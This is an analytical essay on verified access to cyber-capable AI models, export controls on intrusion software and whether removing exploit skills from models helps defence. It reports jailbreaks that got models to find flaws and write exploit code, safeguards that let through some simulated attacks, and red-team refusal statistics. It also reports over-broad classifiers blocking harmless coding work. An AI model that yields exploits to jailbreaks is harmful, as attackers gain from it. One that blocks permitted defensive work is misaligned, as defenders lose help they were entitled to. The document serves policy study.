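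*Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the programme as a trade in which users accept closer surveillance to get models without their filters. Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it in the programme, but only for work on their own systems. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

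Anthropic tested two of these permissions by giving Opus 5.5 ten simulated network attacks from CyScenarioBench, with five attempts at each. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* that without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. This tier does not cover attacks on networks, so the safeguards should have blocked all 50. The four successes suggest how hard it is to let a model read and check exploits while blocking it from using them.

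### A bank, a small testing firm and a lone researcher

Suppose a bank's security team wants help sorting vulnerability reports, investigating alerts and writing detection rules, all of which Defense Access covers. To apply, the bank gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its work, and confirms that its staff log in with a second factor and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will also need a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. The bank should get an answer in about two days and can then give access to as many staff as it likes.

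If the bank has its own penetration testers, they need Red Team Access. The bank must prove that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves every test, and supply evidence of skill, such as testers' certificates or a redacted report. The bank's access does not cover outside testers, whose firm must apply separately. This affects the largest banks in the European Union, which must use external testers for DORA's threat-led tests.

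The small testing firm has four testers and no well-known accreditation. A larger competitor could qualify with a single proof, such as accreditation from CREST or a recent credit for reporting a CVE. Without such proof, the firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a document from a recent job. It must also background-check its staff and use devices and network controls that it manages itself.

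Even then, the firm may only test its own systems. Client work needs a separate approval, which takes about a week and which the firm can't apply for until it has a tier. The whole process takes three weeks at best, longer than a typical penetration test. The firm can give the client only finished work that its staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. The client may also have to accept that Anthropic stores details of unfixed flaws, because the exemption from data retention doesn't cover client work.

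The independent researcher has found a use-after-free, like the one in curl that led to code execution, and wants to know whether an attacker could use it to take over a machine. The researcher can get Defense Access with a photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. Approval can be quick. A researcher writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a block in the morning and approval the same afternoon, under the programme's original rules.

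Defense Access covers validating the flaw, so the model should help the researcher trigger it. Developing the exploit requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. The researcher can report the crash and let the maintainers work out how serious the flaw could be, write the exploit by hand, or use another company's model. Someone who operates as a company and has a CVE credited to it might qualify as a testing firm, if the company also meets the security requirements. Individuals approved before October may have had broader permissions, although for less capable models.

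The rules therefore split the exploitation ladder in the middle. Most maintainers and security teams need only the lower part, which Anthropic makes fairly easy to get. People who work alone have the weakest claim to the upper part under these rules, and they include many of the bug bounty hunters who report flaws to projects like curl.

### OpenAI's programme and the power to choose

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which predates Anthropic's. The newsletter AppSec Santa reports that on 30 April, about two weeks after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. According to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter, OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos.

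Both companies therefore rely on checking who the user is. AppSec Santa takes the similarity between the programmes as a sign that the industry agrees on the problem. The similarity may also reflect pressure on both companies to avoid blame for an attack.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the power this gives AI developers. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. The small testing firm in the example could lose work to a competitor with the same skills and an older accreditation. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

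### The withdrawal of June 2026

Defenders can lose this access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls to both. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

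The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

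On that evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that starts from this comparison. A jailbreak that helps an attacker no more than existing tools do gets the lowest rating, however well it works, and the Amazon jailbreak would probably have received that rating. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and it drafted the scale after the order. The comparison with other models is still a sensible starting point, because an order that withdraws one model achieves little if attackers can use another for the same task.

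Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging more often than before. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The two models were unavailable to most users for nearly three weeks. The jailbreak had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but the Glasswing partners using Mythos to secure critical software also lost access. Partners outside the United States waited longer to get it back than some American ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.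 Verifying a foreign defender may therefore involve checking citizenship as well as competence.

### Compared with removing the skill

If Anthropic had removed the skill of exploit development from the model, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak could not have produced an exploit, and the government would have had less reason to act. Verified access leaves the skill in place, so its safety depends on every safeguard that restricts the skill's use. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it aims to make them require substantial resources. Anthropic wrote in a post about expanding Project Glasswing, around the time of the launch, that making safeguards "both strong and precise enough is a major challenge".

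Identity checks can fail too. Someone who steals a verified tester's account gets the tester's permissions, which is presumably why Anthropic requires short-lived keys and limits the number of users in the higher tiers. A dishonest employee of an honest firm would pass every check, and Anthropic could detect the misuse only from the stored data, perhaps after the attack.

The case for verified access depends on how it affects the defenders who qualify. Anthropic can restore much of the help the bank lost within days, which it could not do if the skill had been removed. It can also correct a block that turns out to be too broad, as it seems to have done with Fable 5.2. Even the June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks.

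Neither removal nor blocking gives a lone researcher a model that will write a full exploit. Removal might even be better for this researcher. If a developer could remove only the more advanced exploit skills, it would have less reason to block requests for a crash, and anyone could get a PoC without verifying their identity. No published experiment has produced such a model. Until one does, a developer that wants to stop attackers from using a capable model has to block requests and decide which defenders to exempt.

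## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

Governments tried to restrict exploit tools years before AI models could write exploits. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, added "intrusion software" to its shared list. The list isn't legally binding, so each state had to write the change into its own law. Under such a control, exporters need a government licence. The United States took more than eight years to bring its version into force, mainly because its first draft would have covered a lot of defensive work.

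### The trade that Wassenaar wanted to stop

The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using commercial Western software to spy on dissidents and human rights activists (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The best-known products were FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System, which let a government take data from a target's computer or phone. Their makers advertised that the products could get past security software. FinFisher's maker claimed it could get past 40 antivirus programs, according to *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, by the campaign group Privacy International. The group had pressed for controls for two years. Britain proposed the control on intrusion software, and France proposed a companion control on systems that monitor the traffic of whole networks.

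Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protections, such as address randomisation and sandboxes. It must also either take or change data on the device, or divert a program from its normal course so that the program runs instructions from outside.

An overlong name that only crashes the surname program would not meet the definition of intrusion software, because it defeats no protection and runs none of the sender's code. An exploit that gets around address randomisation and runs the sender's code would meet it, whether the sender was a spy or a penetration tester.

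Wassenaar controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. It also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, a term that in export law includes technical know-how. The first category includes a spyware company's control console, but also a commercial tool that penetration testers use to launch exploits. A researcher's private notes on how to exploit a flaw could fall under the second.

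Privacy International welcomed the controls but immediately warned that the one on intrusion software was too broad. Just Security also doubted that countries could write rules that covered FinFisher but not vulnerability information or self-updating programs.

### The American draft of 2015

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences, published a draft rule on 20 May 2015. The draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015), would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. BIS stated that the controlled products included penetration testing tools, and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Many testing tools contain encryption and could already be exported under a general exception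 for encryption products, but the draft would have removed that option.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to deny licences by default for any product that contained or supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Under this plan, a penetration tester who wrote a new exploit for a client's software might well have needed a licence. BIS could also have asked applicants for the relevant source code.

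Export law can also treat showing controlled material to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a researcher might have needed a licence to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise applied to foreign nationals living in the country.

The table compares how the draft would have treated some ordinary acts with how the rule that eventually took effect treats them. It assumes the testing tool falls under the new controls rather than the older ones on encryption.

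| Act | Draft of 2015 | Rule in force from March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a vendor abroad about a flaw and its cause | No licence, according to BIS's guidance | No licence |
| Privately explaining to that vendor how to build an exploit, so that it can fix the flaw | Licence | No licence |
| Sending a testing tool to the company's own London office | Licence, with favourable review | No licence |
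| Taking the tool to a client in London on a laptop | Licence | Usually no licence |
| Supplying the tool to a Chinese manufacturer for general security work | Licence | Licence |

A PoC falls between the first two rows. Under the draft, code that only triggers a crash would probably have needed no licence, but a PoC often comes with an explanation of what an attacker could do next, and that explanation might have needed one.

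### Objections and the government's case

BIS received almost 300 comments. Google (2015) said it would need "thousands - maybe even tens of thousands" of licences, because the rules could cover its emails, bug-tracking systems and some in-person conversations. BIS said in its guidance that information about a vulnerability and its causes was not controlled, but Google did not think the text of the rule made that clear.

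Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware told Congress that over half of the flaws outsiders reported to the company in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries. According to HSToday, he believed most of them would have needed a licence to report the flaws. But the European Union already had intrusion software on its control list that year, which suggests the European version did not stop people from reporting flaws, though the reports don't show how many held back.

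The American draft was broader than the others. The digital rights group EFF (2015) argued that a plain reading of it covered exploits themselves, unlike the Wassenaar and British versions. Hinck writes that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies also objected to the shared definition because they thought it covered legitimate products that change how a program runs in order to protect it.

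The government acted because the United States had agreed to the 2013 list, and BIS argued that common rules keep American companies on equal terms with competitors in other member states. BIS published the text as a proposal because it did not know what the effects would be, and specifically asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. It expected to issue broad licences and promised favourable review for exports to most American subsidiaries and to commercial partners in friendly countries. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) reports an assurance that the controls were not meant to cover exploits, but finds that the draft lacked clear protection for research.

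A broad licence might have worked well enough for a company that regularly sends the same tool to the same offices, but it would have helped much less when someone found a flaw and needed to discuss it with strangers abroad the next day.

BIS withdrew the draft. At a congressional hearing in January 2016, Vann Van Diepen of the State Department called controls on cyber tools "a very challenging area" (*Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, 2016). The White House said it supported making intrusion tools available overseas for legitimate security work (Abdollah, *US to rework arms control rule on exporting hacker tools*, 2016). In March, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list altogether. That December, the other members would not agree even to narrower wording.

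### The exemptions of 2017

The members agreed on changes a year later. The broad wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software became "command and control", which describes a spyware console more closely. They also excluded products that only deliver updates the device's owner has authorised.

The most important change for researchers exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Whether an explanation of an exploit is exempt therefore depends on who receives it and why.

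Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, and Mulholland had joined the talks as technical experts. Moussouris writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that the old wording could have delayed an international response to an attack like the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. The other members had already adopted that wording when WannaCry spread in 2017, but the article gives no example of a response that a licence delayed. The danger was plausible, but it is hard to tell from the article how often such delays happened.

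Hinck thought the changes dealt with some of the concerns about sharing vulnerability information. It was less clear how the controls would apply to legitimate tools used for neither of the exempt purposes. For example, a penetration test arranged before anyone has found a flaw or suffered an attack may not fit either exemption.

### The American rule of 2021

BIS published a new rule in October 2021 and, after a delay, brought it into force on 7 March 2022. The Commerce Department said the rule was meant to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices" (quoted in Scheetz, Shane and Nikakhtar, 2021, *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*).

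The rule keeps the Wassenaar controls but adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). An exporter who meets its conditions doesn't have to apply for a licence. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out the conditions, which work roughly as follows:

- ACE never covers countries under the strictest US restrictions.
- It generally doesn't cover government users in a longer list of countries that raise security concerns, or people acting for those governments.
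- In some of those countries, including China and Russia, it doesn't cover private users either, unless they are American subsidiaries, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
- It doesn't apply anywhere if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

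The last condition turns on permission, which the code of an exploit doesn't reveal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains how the rule applies in practice. A researcher can privately send an exploit to a foreign vendor without a licence. A tester can also attack a foreign client's network from a server in the United States without one, because nothing is exported, but might need a licence to install the tool on the client's network first. The rule doesn't control university courses open to the public or anything published, so free public exploit frameworks should fall outside it.

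Some defensive work still falls outside the exemptions. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure doesn't cover two researchers who exchange unpublished exploit methods out of general interest if neither is responsible for fixing the flaw. They may still be able to use ACE, depending on where they live and whom they work for. Training a foreign company's incident responders can require a licence if officials from certain governments attend.

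One company complained that it would have to check whether foreign bug bounty hunters worked for a government before talking to them. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the requirement, arguing that without it a restricted government could get the tools through a contractor (Federal Register, 2022). AI developers that offer verified access now make similar checks.

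### Little evidence of effects

The rule's official record contains only forecasts of its effects. BIS expected about 170 additional licence applications a year. At roughly half an hour each and $30 an hour, the paperwork would cost exporters $2,520 in total. Google alone had expected thousands of applications under the 2015 draft. Both estimates came from parties with an interest in the answer, but such a large difference suggests that the exemptions removed most of the licensing burden.

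The forecast leaves out the work of deciding whether a licence is needed. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), the law firm DLA Piper calls ACE highly fact-specific and thinks this limits its use to a narrow set of exports. A large company has lawyers to work through the conditions, but an independent researcher may decide not to send the email. That decision wouldn't appear in the count because the researcher never files an application. One commenter called the $2,520 a gross underestimate but offered no other figure.

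The 2021 rule received 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the draft six years earlier. The exemptions had probably satisfied many of the earlier critics, though some may have lost interest by then.

The effect on spyware is also unclear. Hinck noted in 2018 that reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued after the EU adopted the controls. The controls therefore did not end the trade, though they may have reduced it. A licence requirement also does little to restrict sales if the government grants the licences.

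### What a law can exempt and a model can't

Under the 2022 rule, an American researcher with private notes on how to exploit a flaw in a router can send them to the German manufacturer without a licence so that it can fix the flaw. The researcher would need a licence to send the same notes to a contractor that spies for the Chinese government. The law can treat the two cases differently because it applies to the act of sending, which has a recipient and a purpose.

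The 2013 Wassenaar definition selected software by what it did, and Wassenaar could repair it by adding a note that exempted disclosure and incident response. Unlearning also selects what to erase by its content, but a developer can't add such an exemption to the forget set, the data a model is made to unlearn, because a description of an exploit technique is the same text whoever will use it. Once the skill is erased, the model can't help a researcher write notes on an exploit, whoever will receive them. Verified access comes closer to the 2022 rule because it depends on who the user is.

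The comparison with export rules fails in one important respect, because the rules left researchers with the skill. A researcher who was refused a licence still knew how to write the exploit and could use it to test systems in their own country or, in most cases, publish it. Removing the skill from a model takes away its help with writing exploits, but it makes nothing illegal. An expert who works by hand could still send exploits to vendors abroad without a licence, which the 2015 draft might have made an offence.

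Export rules also depend on people obeying them, while removing a skill from a model does not. But mistakes in a law are easier to correct than mistakes in removal. BIS withdrew its draft rule before it took effect, and Wassenaar members changed the wording of their controls after four years. A developer that removed too much would have to train the skill back into the model or return to an older copy.

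## Does removing the skill favour attackers?

A developer can remove exploit skills only from its own models. Attackers and defenders who lose that help can both look for another model, so removal favours attackers if they can replace it much more easily than defenders can.

### The argument that it does

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, because the developers monitor and block attackers. Attackers can instead download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind, strip out its safety training and train it further for attacks. Saxe expects defenders to gain more than attackers from strong models that everyone can use, because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack.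 Saxe also thinks skilled attackers have less to gain because they can already break into any organisation they want by traditional methods.

An earlier post by Saxe, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, explains that the release of GLM-5.2 mattered because attackers could run the model privately. An attacker who used a leading closed model left a record of targets and methods on the developer's servers, where investigators might later find it. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's investigators turned to, can run on eight high-end Nvidia chips. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords.

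When a model refuses to explain an exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, calls this burden on defenders a "safety penalty". Attackers avoid it by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. Talos says state-sponsored attackers did so after developers banned them, but gives no figures. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, makes the same complaint about American access rules: "The rules bind one side." Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI software to military commands, and acknowledges a commercial interest in changing those rules.

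All three are about blocks and access rules. If the skill were removed, defenders could not be given exemptions, but attackers could no longer use a stolen account or a jailbreak to get an exploit from the model.

### The argument that it doesn't

Many attackers can't easily switch to a model that still has the skill. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that people with limited computing power can run only small open-weight models, which are usually weaker than the leading closed ones. A model also needs good supporting software to perform well. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concedes that its own system took months of design and specialist knowledge that few people have. But it argues that state-backed groups and organised criminals have this knowledge, and that others can reuse such software once somebody publishes it.

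An attacker who does switch may get a much weaker model. In a June study, Anthropic gave its models 18 recent Firefox security patches and asked them to build exploits for the patched flaws. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about twelve hours, while Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, according to The Decoder.

The study also showed how quickly an attacker can move. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so anyone can see a fix before the update reaches users. Mythos Preview had its first exploit within an hour of a fix becoming public, 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox shipped. A defender with the same exploit would have known how serious the flaw was, but would still have had to wait for the update.

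Defenders may also be able to hire human specialists or buy from a company that builds AI tools for security. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports a claim by one such company, Aisle, that its agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. But if a security company builds its product on somebody else's model, removing the skill from that model would weaken the product too.

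### What theory predicts

The offense-defense balance is how much a technology or restriction helps attackers compared with defenders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought the balance in cybersecurity may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Two pieces of theory offer reasons why it might.

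Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. An attacker gains a zero-day only by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds a of them and the defender finds d, and neither search influences the other, then on average:

zero-days = a × (N − d) / N

When attackers and defenders improve equally at finding flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defenders have already found most of what the attackers find, and further improvement favours defence. If AI models have the skill removed, both sides find fewer flaws, or only the defenders do if the attackers have switched to models that still have it. The table shows the effect for a program with 100 flaws.

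| Each side finds, before removal | Zero-days before removal | If removal halves what both sides find | If it halves only what defenders find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flaws | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| 80 flaws | 16 | 24 | 48 |

If removing the skill affects attackers and defenders equally, it helps defence while most flaws are still undiscovered and harms it once most are known. If it affects only defenders, it always harms them, and the harm is much greater once most flaws are known.

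Most software still seems to be in the earlier stage. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. They also found that severe bugs at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often in the second half of 2026 as in 2025, with no sign that the supply was running out. But different people may be finding the same bugs more often. In October three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.

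The model describes finding flaws, an ability that might remain largely intact if a developer removed only exploit skills. It also assumes that defenders fix what they find. By November, maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 5% of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly, and attackers can still use any flaw that remains unfixed.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers when publishing AI research helps attackers, based on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Ready-made exploit code extends that zone to people with very little skill.

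A model that writes exploits on request should have a similar effect, so removing the skill would set back attackers of low and middling ability much more than an intelligence agency that employs its own exploit developers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a policy only by the most capable attackers, and the reply from *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* has this weakness.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders have a good remedy and can distribute it easily. They think disclosing software flaws often favours defence, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. This gives AI developers a reason to keep skills that help people find and repair flaws. The reason applies less to the final steps of an exploit, which a programmer often doesn't need in order to write the patch.

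### A simple test

The two arguments depend on different values for a few quantities, which can be separated in a simple calculation. Let A be the benefit attackers get from a model's exploit skills, and D the benefit defenders get from all of the model's security skills. Only a share e of D requires exploits. If the exploit skills are removed, attackers can recover a share s of their loss by using other models, and defenders can recover a share t of theirs.

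attackers' loss = A × (1 − s)

defenders' loss = D × e × (1 − t)

Removing the skill helps defence if attackers lose more than defenders. As an invented example, take A = 100, D = 150, e = 0.3 and t = 0.4. Defenders lose 150 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 27. Attackers lose 100 × (1 − s), where s is the share of what they lost that they can replace. The two losses are equal at s = 0.73, so removal helps defence if s is lower and harms it if s is higher. For example, attackers lose 50 if s is 0.5 but only 10 if s is 0.9.

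The break-even point moves a long way when the other numbers change. All of these are invented too.

| What changes | Defenders lose | Removal harms defence if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 0.73 |
| Defenders can replace 80% of their loss (t = 0.8) | 9 | 0.91 |
| Defenders can replace none of it (t = 0) | 45 | 0.55 |
| Most defensive work needs exploits (e = 0.7) | 63 | 0.37 |
| Attackers avoid the model because its developer monitors it (A = 30) | 27 | 0.10 |

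The last row fits Saxe's argument. If attackers already avoid closed models, they lose little when a developer removes the skill from those models, and even a modest loss to defenders is greater.

Good open-weight models do not by themselves make removal harmful, because defenders can download them too. If both sides can replace 70% of what removal takes away, attackers lose 30 and defenders lose 13.5, so removal still helps. With these values of A, D and e, removal helps whenever s and t are equal and below 1. The arguments from Saxe and Talos therefore hold only if attackers can switch far more easily than defenders.

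Whether removal helps can also depend on which attackers do most of the damage, because s is an average across groups of attackers, weighted by how much each group gains. Suppose capable groups get 60% of the attackers' benefit and can replace 90% of it, while weaker attackers get the rest and can replace 30%. Then s is 0.66, and removal helps. If the capable groups get 80% of the benefit, s rises to 0.78, and removal does more harm than good.

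The test puts attacks and defensive work on one scale, although nobody has a common unit for comparing a hospital shut down by criminals with a company that tests its network more thoroughly. An average can also hide a small chance of a disastrous attack. The test assumes that removal is exact, but an unlearning method might also damage a model's ability to read exploits or repair code. It omits human specialists, who could make up for part of the loss on both sides, and the records that attackers leave on a developer's servers, which investigators would lose if attackers moved to private models.

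The test also leaves out time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks shows why time matters, using the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating. In the test's terms, s has risen to 1 while the model has stayed the same.

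### How much attackers can replace

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Other evaluators have found similar or smaller gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier this summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks, but nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack. The institute treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long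 plan.

A gap in months doesn't directly give a value for s, because models released a few months apart can differ a little or a lot. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap in August. Z.ai had let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks during training, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards.

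On a test of exploits for browser engines, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. If this test measured everything attackers want, GLM-5.3 could replace about 86% of what Mythos Preview offers them, which is above the invented break-even point of 73%. But Mythos 5 had already succeeded in 32% of its attempts on ExploitBench. If the conditions were the same, GLM-5.3 could replace only about 37% of what the newer model offers. Removing the skill in August from Mythos Preview, which dates from April, would therefore have hindered attackers little, while removing it from the strongest model available then might have hindered them a lot.

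Attackers can run these models for fairly little money. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who rents a model this way doesn't need to own chips, although the company providing it might keep records. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that users had not yet received, for about $1,000 each. That is cheap for a criminal group, but more than many amateurs would spend on one attempt.

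Open-weight models also seldom refuse an attacker's requests. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a test that their company, Scale AI, ran in September. People wrote 1,849 single requests for help with cyber misuse, using 20 tactics to get models to cooperate, and the company sent the requests to six models. Another model classified each answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

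The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the requests, while every leading closed model stayed below 16% and the two best stayed below 1%. These figures measure how often a model gives harmful help when asked, not how good its exploits are. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the open-weight model could get harmful help on more than 44% of the requests by asking again or training away the refusals. In another test, by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

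There is some sign that attackers are switching to open-source models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking, though these discussions don't show how many succeeded. Lbath and colleagues found that attackers have used AI agents in real incidents, but that no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to them.

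### How much defenders can replace

Defenders can download the same models, as Hugging Face did in July when commercial models refused to help with its investigation. According to Talos, a company that doesn't normally host models may need months to buy chips, and running a large model takes specialists whom most security teams don't employ. The company can instead rent private capacity from a provider that adds no filters of its own, though this is often scarce, or keep using a closed model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls.

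That last arrangement works less well after removal, because a model that answers wrongly instead of refusing never triggers the switch.

Some defenders may also be unable or unwilling to use a Chinese model. Saxe considers it a serious risk to let models under China's indirect control run commands on democratic countries' servers, and wants American developers to release stronger open-weight models. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai wants its models to give open-source developers and small security teams advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving control to a few closed developers. Z.ai benefits if people accept that argument, but curl's maintainers and the lone researcher who can't get Red Team Access are examples of the defenders it wants to help.

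Even a good replacement may arrive too late. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of holding back open-weight releases, recommends measuring how long different defenders take to get an adequate substitute they may legally use, what it costs them, and how long they then take to turn access into working protection. These measurements would give a value of t for each kind of defender, probably much higher for a bank than for a small hospital.

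The share e varies just as much between defenders. Penetration testers need full exploits, while a programmer repairing a known flaw may need only to make the program crash. Public records suggest that such repairs have produced much of the defensive benefit so far. In 2026 software owners issued 2.8 times as many vulnerability records for their own products as a year earlier, while outside parties such as researchers and bounty programmes issued 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues infer from this that software owners have gained the most from AI. If so, e may be fairly low for defenders as a whole, even though it is high for testers, and a low e favours removal.

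### The race between exploits and patches

If AI models were already giving attackers a large advantage, attacks should follow disclosures sooner than they used to. Lbath and colleagues looked for this change in public records.

| Interval | What the records show |
|---|---|
| From private report to fix, in a large disclosure programme | Median of 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026 |
| From private report to fix, Chrome | Median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 in 2026 |
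| From vulnerability record to first public exploit code | Median of 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 and 5 days in 2026 |
| From vulnerability record to CISA's list of exploited flaws | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Listed by CISA on or before the day of the record | 24% to 30% of entries each year, with no trend |

The figures for CISA's list count only flaws that CISA added within 90 days, so they describe the flaws that attackers exploit soonest. The security company Mandiant instead measures the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. This fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks typically began a week before the patch. Most of the fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so removing the skill from models would not reverse it.

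Lbath and colleagues think the figures may have stayed steady since then because defenders are keeping up with more and worse flaws, or because attackers are not yet using AI widely. In the second case, A has been small so far, and removing the skill would have prevented few attacks. The experiments with Firefox patches suggest that A could become much larger.

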